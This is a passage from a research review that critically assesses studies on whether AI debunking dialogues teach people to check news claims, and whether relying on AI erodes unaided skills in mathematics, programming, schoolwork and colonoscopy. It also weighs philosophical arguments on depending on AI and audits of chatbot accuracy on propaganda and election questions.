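Still, the result is hard to dismiss. Return rates were almost identical in the dialogue and control groups, at about 58 percent, and the odds ratios hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between people who returned and people who didn't. The main weaknesses are that the study was small and the researchers did not commit to an analysis beforehand.

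The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and found much smaller effects. Beliefs about the church attack were practically the same in both groups, with an interval for the difference from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. The researchers suggest that fewer people suspected a conspiracy this time, which left less to reduce. On the general beliefs, the difference of 3.3 points was barely significant (p = 0.044). But 86 percent of the dialogue group had returned, compared with 82 percent of the others, and there were some signs that the returners were not typical of their groups. When the researchers gave more weight to returners who resembled the missing people, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

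The study could easily have missed a small effect. If the dialogue lowered general conspiracy beliefs by 2.5 points, about as much as in 2024, the study had only a one in three chance of detecting it.

For this reason the researchers also planned a second analysis, which found that people whose beliefs about Kirk's death had changed more were less conspiratorial a month later. An estimated 12 percent of the change showed up in beliefs about the church attack and 19 percent in the general beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that random assignment doesn't rule out a hidden common cause in this comparison, but they think one is unlikely because the two ratings of the Kirk theory were only minutes apart.

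But noise in the first rating could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people both rate their theory at 70, but one of them would usually rate it at about 60 and happened to pick a high number. That person will tend to give a lower rating the second time, and will probably also be less conspiratorial about other events, whatever the AI says. The link between early change and later beliefs was about as strong among people who never had the debunking dialogue, which we would expect if noise were the cause, though the estimate for them is imprecise.

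### Skill, a shared fact or general doubt

Suppose an AI answers someone's theory about the twin towers by explaining that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Afterwards, the person is also less inclined to believe that explosives brought down a third building that day. They may have become better at checking claims, or they may only have reused the fact about steel, which applies to the third building too. They may also have come to think that conspiracy theories are usually wrong.

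Reusing a fact is a plausible explanation because Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that counterevidence produces most of the effect in these dialogues. In the Trump study, anything people learned about how a gunman could get past the Secret Service would have been relevant to the second attempt too. The church attack had much less in common with Kirk's death, which may be why the effect didn't carry over.

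Some arguments apply more widely than a fact about steel. For example, an AI might point out that a large plot would require thousands of people to keep quiet. This argument is useful, but someone who applied it to every alleged plot would also reject MK-Ultra, which was real and stayed secret for years.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by choosing the right test items. The table shows what each one predicts for someone who has discussed only the Twin Towers.

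| New claim | Better checking | Reusing the fact about steel | Doubt about conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives brought down the third building (false) | Belief falls | Belief falls | Belief falls |
| NASA faked the moon landings (false) | Belief falls | No change | Belief falls |
| The CIA secretly tested drugs on people (true) | Belief holds or rises | No change | Belief falls |
| The CIA never tested drugs on people without their consent (false) | Belief falls | No change | Belief rises |

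The last two claims are the most informative, because only they can distinguish a person who checks claims better from one who just doubts more. The false denial is especially useful, since a person who has only learned to side against conspiracy theories will get it wrong. Neither follow-up on breaking news included a true conspiracy or a false denial, and the 2024 study had only its three true items.

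Another problem with the Trump follow-up is that participants said who would eventually know the truth and whether it would be hidden, rather than judging a specific claim about the second gunman. Their answers measure trust in the authorities and the media as much as the ability to assess evidence.

The AI's strategy in the Trump dialogues is one sign that they might have taught a habit of thinking. Because so little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while information was incomplete, asked questions and recommended credible sources. Such advice would apply to any breaking story. In the Kirk dialogues, where more was known, the AI again relied mainly on facts, and the effect did not carry over to the next event. The contrast fits the idea that general advice transfers better than facts. But the two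 studies also differed in their events, questions and AI models, and the researchers did not assign the AI's strategies at random.

An experiment without dialogue shows how much true claims can add to a test. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The full briefing added a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated 20 claims, seven of them true, on a scale from 1 to 7.

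Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 with every version of the briefing and with none, so the briefing had not made people generally suspicious. On unfamiliar topics, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.42 points wider with the briefing than without it (interval 0.03 to 0.80). Over all 20 claims, it was 0.23 points wider, which was not significant. Guo and colleagues had preregistered both analyses. Participants judged the claims in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. A study of correction dialogues would need to find the same pattern on a delayed test.

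### A chatbot trial in three countries

Jaidka and colleagues designed their 2026 trial in the United States, India and Singapore to test whether people learn a skill. They distinguish object-level learning, in which a person revises a belief about the claim just corrected, from metalearning, in which the person learns the method of checking and can use it on claims that were never discussed. Metalearning is what this report has called transfer to new claims.

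The trial used genuine photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio, with a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. These items suit a test of teaching because a reader can expose most of them with the same three steps: looking at what the picture shows, finding where it came from, and comparing the original caption with the new one.

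The researchers assigned 4,282 people at random to one of four activities:

- Some got links to sources, without an explanation.
- Some read a written fact-check that explained why the caption was wrong.
- Some talked to a chatbot that led them through the checks in five steps, asking a question at each and giving its verdict only at the end.
- A control group saw unrelated news and got no correction.

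Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group judged the items slightly better than the control group, with an average score of 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.21 (d = 0.097, p = 0.023). The gains from the written fact-check and the links were smaller and not significant. However, the chatbot group scored only about 0.03 points higher than people who read the fact-check, well within the margin of error, so the trial doesn't show that conversation worked better than text. All three kinds of correction made people a little less willing to share false items.

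A week later, about half of the participants took another test without help. For each kind of correction, the researchers calculated the change in the group's score since the first session and subtracted the change in the control group. The result was +0.017 for the links, −0.014 for the written fact-check and −0.100 for the chatbot. The chatbot's figure was not significant (p = 0.090), and its confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.02.

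Some participants saw claims they had already judged in the first session, while others saw new ones. Only the new claims test metalearning. The table shows the chatbot's results relative to the control group, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Immediate gain | Change over the week | Repeated claims | New claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.06 | −0.01 | Rose | About zero |
| India | +0.05 | −0.16 | Fell | Fell by a similar amount |
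| Singapore | +0.07 | −0.15 | Fell | Rose slightly |
| All three | +0.06 | −0.10 | – | – |

Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced object-level learning but no metalearning, and that in India it may even have made people worse at judging new claims. They suggest that people respond to a chatbot socially, trusting its verdict because its replies are attentive and its tone is confident, and so never practice the procedure behind it.

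The transcripts give some support to this. When asked to describe the parade photograph, one American answered, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot carried on, supplied the original article and caption itself, and eventually explained the mismatch. Like the people in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, this person was led to the right answer without having to find the evidence. Few participants gave the chatbot substantive feedback at the end, and most who did accepted its verdict.

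### What the trial can show

The paper's figures show that the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared after a week, but not that it had reversed, as the paper describes. After the first session, the chatbot group was ahead of the control group by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. It then lost the reported 0.10 points relative to the control group, which would put it about 0.04 points behind after a week. This calculation is rough, because only about half of the participants are in the follow-up, but a gap of that size is well within the margin of error.

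It is also unclear how many of the test items were true, which casts doubt on the scoring. According to the description of the materials, all six items in the first session were fake, but according to an appendix, each item was labelled true or false. The paper never gives the number of true items. People rated how truthful and how fake each item seemed, and they scored higher on a false item the more fake and less truthful they rated it.

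If all six items were false, a person could get a perfect score just by distrusting everything. If five were false and one was true, a person who became one point more suspicious of every item would still gain two-thirds of a point. The immediate gain from the chatbot was less than a tenth of that amount. Before the first test, the researchers also told the three correction groups, but apparently not the control group, that they had seen "many true and false news" items, which may have made them more suspicious. So the immediate gain may have been partly response bias, and the later decline may have been suspicion wearing off.

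The results for individual countries are also less informative than they look. The paper reports at least 15 estimates of how the chatbot's effect changed over the week, using different countries, baselines and sets of claims. Two are significantly negative and one is significantly positive. The largest decline, 0.53 points in India, appears only when the researchers measure the change from the last false item each person judged in the first session, which is a noisy baseline because it is a single item. When they use the average of all the items people judged, the decline is 0.16 points and not significant.

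The significant decline in Singapore was on repeated claims. It came from comparing 51 people with 62 and may be due to chance. Churina and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that repetition can make a claim seem truer. The chatbot quoted the false captions back to people, so its users may have read them more often than the control group. Either way, the Singapore results show no sign of harm on new claims.

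Jaidka and colleagues attribute the American gain on repeated claims to practice from seeing the items before. But practice should have helped the control group just as much, so subtracting that group's change would have removed the practice effect. Unlike the control group, the corrected groups had been told which claims were false. They may have remembered this, which would be lasting object-level learning.

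A formal test found no evidence that the chatbot's effect differed between countries (p = 0.77), so it is premature to look for different mechanisms in India and Singapore. The paper's claim that richer forms of correction fade more is also premature. The links and the written fact-check both had later changes close to zero, so the supposed trend depends entirely on the chatbot's uncertain result.

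The researchers calculate that the combined analysis had 49 percent power, so a study of this size would detect a true decline as large as the observed one about half the time. They also argue that the Indian result based on a single item is real and "not lucky noise", because its power was 92 percent. But power calculated from an observed effect only restates the p-value. Any result with p = 0.0008 has a calculated power of about 92 percent, even if it arose by chance, so the figure is not additional evidence that the decline is real.

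The paper's counts for India also conflict. It lists 781 people as assigned to the chatbot or the control group but analyses 889 for the same comparison. Participants there judged only two or three items each in the first session, so their individual scores are especially unreliable.

These problems weaken the evidence of harm more than the evidence against a large benefit. If the chatbot had taught a method that people could still use a week later, its users should have been ahead of the control group on new claims. They were level in the United States, slightly ahead in Singapore and behind in India. In the Althea experiment, neither AI version helped people judge new claims after ten days more than unrelated news did. No experiment has yet shown that a correction dialogue makes people better at telling new true claims from new false ones after a delay, though a small benefit or loss remains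 possible.

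## Does using AI weaken unaided judgement?

Correction dialogues could do more harm than failing to teach if people get used to asking an AI whether a story is true and become less able to tell on their own. Rani and colleagues recorded a fall in unaided accuracy over a month of news dialogues, but they couldn't establish the cause because they had no comparison group that never used the AI. Studies of other tasks, including fractions, programming, schoolwork and colonoscopy, were better controlled or much longer. Several of these also found worse performance without the AI, though not always for a reason that should worry news readers.

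### Four explanations for a drop

Suppose the woman who believed the hospital headline spends a year asking an AI about every doubtful story. One evening the AI is unavailable, and she judges ten headlines badly. She may not be trying hard, because she is used to getting an answer in seconds. She may have missed a year of practice that would have improved her judgement. She may have lost an ability she had a year ago. Or the test may be unfair, because the headlines are unusually hard or she is tired.

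| Explanation | What is true of her | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | She could still judge well if she tried. | Pay a random half of AI users and a random half of non-users for correct answers. Payment should help the AI users more. |
| Missed practice | She is as good as she was, but would have improved without the AI. | Compare AI users with people who practised alone and with people who did something unrelated. AI users should trail the first group and match the second. |
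| Lost skill | She is worse than she was. | Test people before and after on equally hard items. AI users should decline more than people who neither used the AI nor practised, even when everyone has a reason to try. |
| Unfair test | Anyone would have done badly. | Give AI users and non-users the same items at the same point in the session. Both groups should do equally badly. |

These causes can also combine, and Trattner's Tool-Removal Cost can't separate them.

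Skills fade when people stop using them. Trattner cites research on airline pilots who flew in automated cockpits. The skills they rarely practised deteriorated, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. But those pilots had learned the skills thoroughly and then gone a long time without using them, unlike the participants in most AI experiments.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

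*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the third experiment, people answered questions about short texts, five with the AI and then three without it.

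Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed, so neither a skip nor a wrong answer cost them anything. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

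The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers' exclusion rule may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. In the second, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before practice and excluded people based on their scores. The gap shrank to 6 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 12. The comparison group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did. An unfair test is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups faced the same problems at the same point after a similar change to the screen.

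Liu and colleagues emphasise effort, suggesting that people who get answers in seconds come to expect them, so ordinary work feels slow. The AI group did skip more problems in every experiment, although the difference was not significant in the second. Because a skip counts as a wrong answer, the solve rate reflects both effort and ability. In the second experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 3 percentage points higher and its solve rate 6 points lower. Even if the group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, skipping would explain only half of the gap in solve rates. The proportion is about the same in the other two experiments. The rest of the gap could come from carelessness, which is also a lack of effort, or from missed practice.

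Missed practice is a plausible explanation because the comparison group had just worked through similar problems. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem. People without the AI had tried to solve it a few minutes earlier, while many AI users had probably only copied the answer.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, while the comparison group's score barely changed. This drop may not reflect a loss of skill, because the final test was harder. The pretest contained only one-step problems, such as 3/5 + 1/4, but two of the three final problems were longer. Practice may have made up for the extra difficulty in the comparison group, in which case someone who learned nothing from practice would score lower without having forgotten anything.

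How people used the AI was also correlated with how well they did later. Those who mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent, well above the comparison group's 77. They are unlikely to have learned anything from a chatbot they didn't use, so they were probably more diligent or more able to begin with. The same could be true of people who asked for hints, although the groups' pretest scores were similar.

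People took all of these tests immediately after using the AI. The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If impatience caused the effect, it might be gone by the next morning.

### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and so had no Trio skills to lose. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could ask GPT-4o for help or for the finished code. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

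The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percent rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large for such a short session, and the AI users did not finish significantly faster. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed both.

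Missed practice explains this better than the other causes. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. But participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic says the study does not settle whether such scores predict long-term skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

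| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

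The people who repeatedly had the AI check their code sent many messages and took the longest, yet they scored lowest. Evidently, people can be busy with an AI without practising the skill. But the groups are tiny (the 86 percent comes from two people), and people chose their own approach, so the scores may reflect differences between the people as much as the approaches they used.

An experiment with a delayed test found the opposite overall effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some students, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 percent. On a second unaided test a week later,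 they were still 3.9 points ahead.

The conflict may come from what students had to learn. An AI that explains carbon capture well teaches students what they need for the test, whereas a programmer who receives working code can use it without learning how it works. Most of Contractor and Reyes's AI users worked with the chatbot as a tutor, and only 9 percent mainly had it do the work for them. Those students wrote better essays with the AI, but not when they wrote without it a week later. If about half of the students in the study had access to the AI, though, this 9 percent was only about seven people. The delayed test also covered a topic students had already studied, so it measured retention rather than transfer to a new topic.

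Other results are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Trattner describes an earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people made better decisions in a changing situation while an AI helped them, but the researchers detected no lasting loss or gain in skill. This is some evidence that AI help doesn't always leave people worse off.

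### Years of schoolwork

To study effects that build up over months or years, researchers have had to follow people who decided for themselves whether to use AI. The largest such study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. By June 2025, about 80 percent said they used AI. The researchers compared how students' marks changed after they started using AI with how marks changed among students who never used it.

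About six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and they finished each assignment about 19 minutes faster. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The estimated losses eventually reached 24 percent on high school entrance exams and 18 percent on college entrance exams.

These effects are very large, and the students were not assigned to use AI at random. Someone who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fell this far among students who weren't using AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when few students used it. Future users also had nearly the same marks as non-users before they started using AI. This makes a hidden cause less likely, but students reported their starting dates from memory, in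 a survey that their teachers sent them.

The losses seem to come from missed practice. About four in five AI users finished homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. Scores on monthly exams, which cover recent lessons, fell within six months, while scores on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to fall fully. This delay would fit students failing to learn what they were studying at the time. If using AI had mainly damaged what they already knew, entrance exam scores should have fallen sooner.

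American data also suggest that students practise less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long college students spent on word problems and on graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, on an online mathematics platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The difference disappeared when students were supervised, so they were probably giving word problems to an AI rather than solving them faster themselves.

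### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence for loss of an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

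The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients had changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences may remain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for American specialists, Zhou (2025) also notes that it did not record how long doctors spent looking. They may have hurried because they had so many more patients.

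Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent from before the AI arrived, although trials usually find that such systems raise detection. Something else, such as different patients or less time for each one, may have lowered detection on all days, and the AI made up for part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that using the AI had made the doctors worse without it. They suggest that doctors who rely on an AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. But that would be a loss of effort or attention, not of the ability to recognise an adenoma. Losing that ability after three months would be surprising in people with decades of experience.

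A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was permanently removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but the lasting part of this rise disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

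This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, though the interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about 5 points. The AI hadn't helped them much, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could hide a small loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, so they may have kept expecting it to help. If a change in attention caused the decline, the decline could fade once the AI was gone.

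### Worse than others or worse than before

News reports often describe all of these results as AI making people worse. This can mean that AI users did worse than people who practised without AI, or that they did worse than they had before. The table separates the two.

| Study | Compared with people who worked without AI | Compared with their own earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 6 points lower | About 4 points lower, on harder problems |
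| Shen and Tamkin | About 15 to 17 points lower | No earlier level, since the library was new to everyone |
| Contractor and Reyes, after a week | 3.9 points higher | Not a comparable test |
| Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exams | 20% lower | Unknown, since each exam covered new material |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No such group | 6 points lower, with different patients |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | No such group | About 1 point lower, not significant |

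Most of the evidence of harm is in the middle column. A Chinese student whose exam marks fell may well have known more mathematics than six months earlier, because the later exams covered new topics. The student still has reason to regret using AI, since classmates who did their own homework learned more. But the student can make up for missed practice by starting to practise, and we don't need to assume that AI damaged any existing skill. Only the Polish study reports a substantial fall in performance on the same task among people who already had the skill, and it had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI.

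### From fractions to the news

Skipping practice holds people back only if the practice would have taught them something. People learn fractions by doing them because the same method works each time, and the participants saw the solution when they made a mistake. People who read headlines alone seldom find out which ones they misjudged. In the Althea experiment, those who searched the web did best on new claims ten days later, but this comparison had serious weaknesses. If searching does teach people to check claims, they lose some of that learning when an AI replaces their searches, but probably not when they use it on headlines they would otherwise have scrolled past.

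Shen and Tamkin's result is most relevant to people who are still learning to check sources, such as schoolchildren. If a chatbot tells them where every photograph came from, they may never learn how to find out themselves. Contractor and Reyes's result also suggests a benefit. After an AI explains vaccines to someone, that person may be better at judging the next vaccine story because they know more about the subject, though this wouldn't help them with the rainwater tax.

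The loss of effort that Liu and colleagues describe could carry over more easily, because checking headlines is tedious and unpaid. A typical headline test has no skip button, so a person who stops trying will guess or go by first impressions. The large decline in the month-long study was on the test taken minutes after four long conversations, when a loss of effort would be most likely to show.

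The most relevant comparison for detecting a loss of skill is with people who neither used an AI nor practised. In the Althea experiment, both AI groups did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news. There was therefore no sign of a large loss after a single session, but the experiment didn't test the effect of asking an AI about the news every day for years.

AI-assisted colonoscopy is less like a correction dialogue than like scrolling through a platform that automatically labels false posts. The doctors were looking for something that most examinations don't contain, with a system that usually pointed it out. People scrolling would be doing much the same. If they came to rely on the labels, they might pay less attention to unlabelled posts, including false ones the system had missed. In a correction dialogue, the person has already picked out a claim to discuss.

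## Is unaided judgement the right goal?

Researchers test whether AI dialogues build a skill by taking the AI away and seeing how people do alone. One could object that this is the wrong test, because an AI can be useful without teaching a skill, as a calculator is useful without teaching arithmetic. If an accurate AI is always at hand, it may protect people from false news better than a skill that takes months to build and may fade.

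### The case for depending on others

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people can rationally believe things without having the evidence for them. His examples included his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

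Hardwig argues that if a physicist has good evidence for relativity, and he has good reason to think she has done the necessary work, then he has good reason to believe it too. His reason is about the physicist, so it adds nothing to the scientific case for relativity. But he thinks it makes his belief rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their society learned more.

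Hardwig also argued that rational people sometimes refuse to think for themselves. A patient whose doctors disagree has a hard choice, but should not read up on the illness and make his own diagnosis. Hardwig considered Kant's advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal. Anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

This argument applies to headlines if the AI judges them much better than the person does. Suppose someone gets 60 percent of headlines right alone, 70 percent after a course in checking, and 85 percent by accepting an AI's verdicts. Taking the course and never using the AI would give this person better results only if the AI were unavailable for more than 60 percent of headlines. The calculation leaves out people who do both. For them, the skill is worth having only if it improves on the AI's verdicts or helps when there are none.

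### Thinking for oneself with help

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) defends intellectual autonomy but accepts much of this. In one example, a hockey fan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would lead the all-time points table even without his goals. Adding up the old match records would waste the fan's time and might introduce a mistake. Still, Matheson thinks something is wrong with an intellectual life that leaves nearly everything to others, even when the motive is a love of truth. He argues that working through a question can be valuable even if the attempt fails.

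Matheson contrasts thinking for yourself with "mere deference", which is accepting a claim solely on someone's say-so. People can get their evidence from others and still weigh it themselves. By this standard, the woman who believed the hospital headline thinks for herself if she considers what the AI tells her about the photograph and decides whether it settles the matter. This kind of autonomy does not require her to manage without help, so its defenders need not insist on an unaided test.

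Matheson also lists situations in which people cannot defer to experts. There may be no time to consult one, no expert on the question yet, or no way for an outsider to tell who the experts are. Breaking news often creates such situations. An hour after a shooting, an AI may have little to search except rumours.

Hardwig's own argument limits how far we can trust an AI, because he says a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If the AI accurately summarises a reporter's interview with the hospital, the chain ends with the reporter. If the AI invented the interview, no one in the chain has the evidence, though the answer may look just as convincing.

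### How often chatbots are wrong

Even a calculator is safer for someone who knows some arithmetic. A person who means to multiply 19 by 21 but types 190 will get 3,990, and can see that this is far too large because 20 times 20 is 400. Someone who can't check an AI's verdict on a headline has no similar way to notice a mistake. The AI might also be designed to mislead, as it was in the experiments on promoting conspiracies.

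Ordinary errors can also do harm. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues as evidence that a language model's imperfect fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even while people have the fact-checks in front of them. The model is now old, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a fallible adviser than of how often current chatbots make mistakes.

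NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one of the more encouraging recent tests. NPR's journalists worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, to choose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

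On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery. Search engines failed to challenge a false story more often than the chatbots did. A search engine counted as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. This supports Hardwig's side, because someone who gives up chatbots for a search engine may be switching to a worse source.

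But all 15 stories were false, so the test can't show how often chatbots reject true ones. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

Chatbots got some simpler questions about voting wrong before the American midterm elections, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The figures come from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), whose *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* covers seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

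Claude got about one in three voting questions wrong, Copilot about one in four and ChatGPT about one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar.

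Other 2026 audits found higher error rates. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that included election questions.

| Subject | Tools | Poor answers | What counted as poor |
|---|---|---|---|
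| Foreign propaganda (NPR) | Six chatbots | About 25% | Repeating the false story or only partly correcting it |
| Pro-China claims (Lin and Blachez) | Ten Western chatbots | 24% | Failing to debunk the claim |
| Pro-China claims (Lin and Blachez) | Seven Chinese chatbots | 53% | Failing to debunk the claim, often by declining to answer |
| Voting procedures (Innovating for the Public Good) | Seven AI services | 13.9% | Getting a stated fact wrong or giving outdated information |
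| Elections (Bloomberg Government) | Four chatbots | Nearly 36% | Making at least one factual error |

These rates are not comparable, because the questions and the scoring differed, but they do show why a chatbot is harder to trust than a calculator. A calculator is about equally reliable whatever numbers one types in, while a chatbot's accuracy depends on the product, the subject and even the language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. Accuracy can also get worse over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false claims about the news 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later.

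Hardwig's argument holds only when people have good reasons to trust the expert. A voter who knows that chatbots catch most foreign propaganda still has little reason to trust them about a registration deadline.

### Judging the AI's answers

A middle view is that people will keep asking AIs about the news, so the skill worth testing is knowing when to accept the answer. Matheson distinguishes first-order questions, such as whether human activity is changing the climate, from higher-order questions about whom to trust on the subject. On the middle view, people who are good at higher-order questions can leave many first-order ones to an AI.

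Hardwig was pessimistic about this. He thought a layman could spot only the more obvious quacks, and that asking a second expert about the first only extends one's dependence. His view fits physics better than news headlines. The woman can't check a physicist's mathematics, but she can open the article the AI cites about the flu outbreak and see whether it contains the photograph. NPR describes research which found that the sources cited in Google's AI summaries did not support about one in nine factual claims. Readers could catch many of these by opening the sources.

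They also have to read the whole answer. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, suggests asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, which he says usually produces a better answer. This is quick, but it leaves the judging to the same AI, so it won't help much if the AI is designed to mislead or can find only bad sources. In those cases people need to trace a claim or read laterally, just as they would without AI. The middle position therefore still leaves much of the need to teach people to check claims. It mainly gives researchers a reason not to rely on tests that forbid all outside help.

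### A button for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's design can prompt people to check it. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some got the answer in a very conversational style and others in a plainer one. The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four designs:

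- The chatbot offered no way to verify the answer.
- A small icon warned that the information might be wrong.
- Participants had to click a verification button before they could continue.
- The same kind of button was there, but clicking it was optional.

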